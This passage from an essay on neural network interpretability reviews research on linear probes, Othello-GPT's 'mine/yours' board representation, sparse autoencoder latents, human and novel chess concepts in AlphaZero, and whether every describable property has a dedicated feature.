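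As a control, he shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they did no better than 75% on the combination. A probe can reach 75% just by detecting "at least one of the two", which is wrong only when both are true. So the combination was detectable because of training, not just because the text had passed through a large network.

This finding makes it puzzling that many probes trained on a narrow set of texts transfer reasonably well. Suppose the activation is (a, b, ab), where a and b are each 1 or −1, and a researcher trains a probe for a using only examples in which b is 1. There, ab always equals a, so the difference of means, which serves as the probe, is (2, 0, 2). On new inputs with b = −1, the score is 2a + 2ab = 2a − 2a = 0, and the probe fails completely. Every probe trained on a narrow set of texts should have this problem.

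Marks and several people who replied thought that combinations might vary less than the properties they are made from. For example, if the third entry is only 0.3ab, the difference of means is (2, 0, 0.6). The score is 2.18a when b is 1 and 1.82a when b is −1, so the probe still works, although the score varies slightly with b.

The replies also suggest how a model could end up with combinations it doesn't need. One proposal is that two features interfere, so that a model computes each slightly differently when the other is active. Another is that combinations are by-products of useful ones. Marks's own example was a model that detects the name "Michael Jordan". Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael, let j be 1 if the last name is Jordan, and let both be 0 otherwise. A neuron can detect the full name by computing

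q = max(0, m + j − 1)

Once q exists, m + j − 2q is 1 when exactly one of the names is present and 0 otherwise. This second property can therefore be read from the network, even though the network doesn't use it. A person could describe the property in words, find it with a probe, and wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

The effect may not be universal. One person who replied reported a preliminary result from a similar test on another model, which combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Each property could be read with more than 90% accuracy on its own, but the combination reached only 75%, the score you would get by detecting whether at least one of the properties was present.

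Another reply answers part of the question with a proof. For N independent yes-or-no properties, there is one statement of the form "an odd number of the properties in this group are true" for every possible group. The reply uses a theorem by Forster to show that the number of entries an activation needs to make all these statements linearly readable grows at least as fast as 2^(N/2). For 25 properties, there are about 33.5 million such statements, and the bound is 5,792 entries. Activations in Llama 2 13B have 5,120, so these precisely defined properties cannot all be perfectly linearly readable from one of its activations, however the model was trained. The proof does not rule out reading them approximately, or reading any particular one of them perfectly.

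### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Othello-GPT is a good test because everyone agrees on the facts about an Othello board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid, and opposing discs caught in a line between two of a player's own change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, such as "D3, E3", without the board or the rules, and had to predict the next move.

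The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on the test games.

Legal moves depend on the board, so the argument from correct answers implies that the model has at least the board information needed to find them. Li and colleagues tried to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, while adding that layer hardly helped on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board,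 but not in a simple linear form.

The next year, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
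| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference follows from the example with a and b. Let a be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let b be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is "mine" when ab is 1. If the network stores ab and b, recovering the colour means multiplying them, since (ab)b = a, and a linear readout can't multiply two stored values. The 75% is roughly what a probe would get by recognising empty squares and guessing the colours of the discs. About 53% of squares are empty on average over a game, and guessing would get about half of the remaining 47% right, for a total of about 76.5%.

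Representing the discs as "mine" and "yours" makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one procedure for every move instead of one for black and another for white. People watching a game naturally describe the discs by colour, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful for a network that always has to supply the next move. Both descriptions are easy to put into words, but only the one using "mine" and "yours" was linearly readable.

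Interventions also support the second description. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. But the model didn't always need to work out the whole board first. From about the middle of the game, it more and more often found the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read every square correctly. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough.

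### Is the board a list of directions?

Later work supports the finding about "mine" and "yours", and some of it favours Wentworth's hypothesis. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) also found that the board could be read linearly in this form, even in a model with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and reported that they learned very similar board features. This is evidence that the task favours certain features, but because all seven had the same task, it doesn't show that models trained on different tasks would learn the same features.

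Even in such a simple world, it is unclear how many features there are. Reading 64 squares with three possible labels each takes 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one list of numbers for each square s, rₛ, and one for each label y, f_y. Their probe turns the activation into a matrix B and gives each combination the score

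rₛ · (B f_y)

This is similar to Zhang and McCoy's proposal that a language model multiplies a list for each word by a list for its role. The probe was 99% accurate with 56,582 adjustable numbers, while the 192 directions needed 98,304. Using the probe to edit the board represented in the activations changed the model's moves as expected, and the researchers could calculate the 192 directions from the probe. So the network might have 192 features for statements such as "my disc is on E4", or a smaller set of features for squares and owners and a way of combining them. The same information can be read from the activations under either description, but the two differ in what counts as a single feature.

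A model can also predict different legal moves for the same board, even when a probe can read that board from its activations. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, where the same moves are legal, but the model sometimes accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced contained illegal moves. A probe that reads most squares correctly on ordinary games would not reveal this problem, because it only tests whether the board can be recovered.

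### How much of the board has its own latent?

Work on Othello also distinguishes properties that can be read from a network's activations from properties that have a dedicated unit. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and a similar chess model, then scored them on coverage and reconstruction. To measure coverage, they found the single latent that best matched each statement about a square and averaged the F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they rebuilt the board from all the latents that were at least 95% precise for some statement.

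| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Latents, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two scores can be far apart because several narrow latents can each cover part of one concept. Suppose my disc is on E4 in 100 positions, and five latents are each active on a different 20 of them and on nothing else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33, but together the five identify every position correctly.

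The probes show that the statements about squares were linearly readable, so the network had this information even where the dictionaries had no latents for it. The dictionaries divided the information differently from the way people do. They also lost some of it, since even the best ones reconstructed the board less well than the probes did. Finding no latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it, even when the concept is as simple as a disc on a square.

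### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Networks trained on human writing might contain human concepts only because they learned them from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero could not have learned chess concepts this way, because it trained by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network, combined with a search through possible moves, played better than any human.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used sparse linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. They took many definitions from conventional chess programs, which contain formulas for ideas such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety. The simplest concepts included whether a player had a passed pawn, one with no enemy pawns in its way, and the most complex was an overall evaluation of the position. They fitted probes at every level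 of the network and at many stages of its training.

A successful probe would mean little for some of these concepts. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, is already a weighted sum of the pieces on the board:

9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × bishops + 3 × knights + pawns

A linear probe can predict some properties from the input alone, so McGrath and colleagues compared probes on the activations with probes on the input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

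Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. The researchers tried to predict its evaluation of positions from sets of human concepts, to see which ones mattered for its judgement. Material was the main predictor early on, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way, as one would expect if the game itself makes some concepts useful. But the development of AlphaZero's play also differed notably from the history of human chess.

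The probes' predictions were closely related to the human definitions but tended to leave some of the variation unexplained, and positions with large errors had features in common. AlphaZero may compute something close to king safety that differs from the human definition in some kinds of position, or it may compute the same thing in a form that a linear probe can't fully recover. McGrath and colleagues note that their probes measure only correlation.

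This is some of the best evidence for natural abstractions, because the network learned concepts that people had found independently. But it comes from a game with fixed rules, and the researchers tested concepts that experts already considered useful. Nobody expects self-play to produce a concept with no apparent use in the game, such as whether the number of pieces on dark squares is prime.

### The London boroughs with no latent

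Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

The simplest explanation is that the dictionary was too small, so its latents represented more frequent subjects instead of rarely mentioned boroughs. The researchers found that a concept's chance of having a latent depended on how often it appeared in the training data. On this account, a large enough dictionary would have a latent for every borough.

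Some boroughs may also have no direction at all. A model might store each borough as a point on a map, with one number for how far east it is and another for how far north, and use these numbers to identify neighbouring boroughs. A linear readout could separate a borough at the edge of the map from all the others, but not a borough in the middle, just as no single temperature cutoff separates lukewarm from both cold and hot. The model would therefore have the information about the middle borough without having a direction for it.

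A model might also produce the name through a chain of smaller steps. To write "Tower Hamlets", it has to produce "Tower" at a suitable point in the list and then follow it with "Hamlets". The weights that do this are part of the model whether or not a middle-layer latent represents the borough.

A probe trained on texts about the missing boroughs could help decide between these explanations. If it found a direction that identified a borough in new texts, and changing the activation along that direction changed what the model wrote about that borough, the dictionary would have missed a real feature, which counting latents can't show.

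### The strong feature hypothesis

Concluding from the missing boroughs that a larger dictionary would find millions more features requires a further assumption, which critics call the strong feature hypothesis. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions. The strong version is that everything a network computes with is a direction, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand by itself. If that were true, a long enough list of latents would fully describe a model, and people could look for dangerous behaviour by reading it.

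Few researchers defend the hypothesis in exactly this form, but plans to make AI safe by cataloguing features depend on something close to it. The first half of the hypothesis conflicts with findings such as the circle of weekdays, where a single direction can't give the position of every day. A supporter could save the hypothesis by counting the whole circle as one feature, but each such extension makes it harder to test.

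The second half has a different weakness. Computer programs often contain variables that are useful only inside the program, such as a counter for how many times a step has been repeated, and a network could have similar variables. They would be perfectly regular, and changing them would change the output, but the inputs on which they are active might have nothing in common that a person would recognise. A person has to understand the whole procedure to see what a counter is for.

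Critics also question whether a system has to represent everything it can do. In *Styles of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". Suppose a chess player has a picture of the board in mind. Something still has to use the picture to choose a move. If that required a description of the rules, something would have to apply the description, which would require another description, and so on without end. At some point, the system must act correctly without consulting another description. Dennett called this tacit representation.

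For example, AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search through thousands of possible continuations gave the first move a better average result. The preference appears in the output, but no activation has to represent the reason for it. Similarly, a model could reliably act as if it had a goal because many separate habits favour the same outcome. "It is trying to win material" might then describe the model's behaviour well without corresponding to any feature.

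This question matters most for properties of the model's behaviour. If a model can correctly identify a property of its input, such as whether a text is in French, it must have that information. But pursuing a goal is a pattern across many inputs, so the activation for any one input need not contain it.

The criticism shows that a network could work without explicit representations, but not that any particular network does, and Othello-GPT turned out to represent the board very explicitly. An unanswered LessWrong question, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, asks why a network should be expected to form features that match human categories at all. The evidence from board games suggests that a network will form such features when they are useful for its task, though it may represent a piece as "mine" rather than "black".

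### Features without words

A network can also contain features that people have no word for. The first-letter latents in Gemma are a modest example, since they detected roughly "this letter near the start", a category nobody had needed before. AlphaZero is a more interesting example because it plays better than the people who would have to name its concepts.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in *PNAS*), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people don't already have. They used versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training to pick out complex positions, then looked for sparse directions in the network's activations without using human labels. They kept a direction only if another AI system could learn the concept from examples and the concept was new, which they judged by comparing how activations vary in AlphaZero's games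 and in human games.

The researchers then asked four of the world's top grandmasters to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. The players studied AlphaZero's choices and parts of its search in some positions, and tried to solve others. All four did better after studying, which suggests that people could learn the concepts even though chess players had no established names for them.

Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. A player might also learn to find the right moves without learning the same concept as the network, just as a probe can give the right labels for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues considered only linear directions, and they note that a single plan in chess may combine several concepts. Concepts that aren't linear directions, or that grandmasters can't learn, would not have appeared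 in the results.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing words for concepts that can be learned but have no name. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. The method gives people a way to control something the model can do, but it doesn't show that the model already had a single feature for it, because training could have built the embedding from several existing features.

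### Can people understand whatever a network learns?

New words will help only if people can understand what they refer to. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise, or do well on inputs they were not trained on. They call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism.

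Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reasoning starts from compression. A network that generalises must have found some regularity in the data, so its behaviour can be described more briefly than by listing all its answers, whereas one that has only memorised its examples needs a separate entry for each and leaves nothing more general to explain. They think the generalising network's internal computation already contains an explanation, which researchers try to extract. A good explanation has to match the intermediate steps as well as the output. A program that always predicted the same moves as Othello-GPT would not be a good explanation of it if the program tracked black and white discs while the network tracked "mine" and "yours".

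A short description can still be hard to understand. Compressing a document makes the file smaller but unreadable, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, so explanations have to compress in a way that helps people understand. According to the principle, such explanations exist for networks that generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal causes, can't succeed unless the principle is true. This is a good reason for the field to hope that it's true but isn't evidence that it is, though the grandmasters' improvement is a small piece of evidence.

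The principle is that people can come to understand what a network has learned. Even if this is true, it doesn't imply that the network has a feature for every property people can describe. Someone could fully understand Othello-GPT and find that it has no direction for "black". The principle therefore doesn't imply the claim about the San Francisco neuron, which is that the network must contain a match for a human description.

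### Which version of the claim survives

A property that people can state need not be readable from a network's activations, because no activation of limited size can make all the combinations of a few dozen properties linearly readable at once. Much simpler examples, such as the squares of an Othello board, show that a property also need not have its own neuron or latent.

If a model reliably gives correct answers about an input, the activations that lead to them must contain the information that distinguishes those answers. If a property also helps with much of the model's ordinary work, we can reasonably expect a simple readout for that property or a close relative of it. The relative may need different words, as "mine" did, or words that don't exist yet. We can strongly expect a language model to have such a readout for French, and a probe can test this. If CLIP reliably recognises San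 Francisco, its activations must contain the information it needs to do so, but it need not have a neuron for the city.
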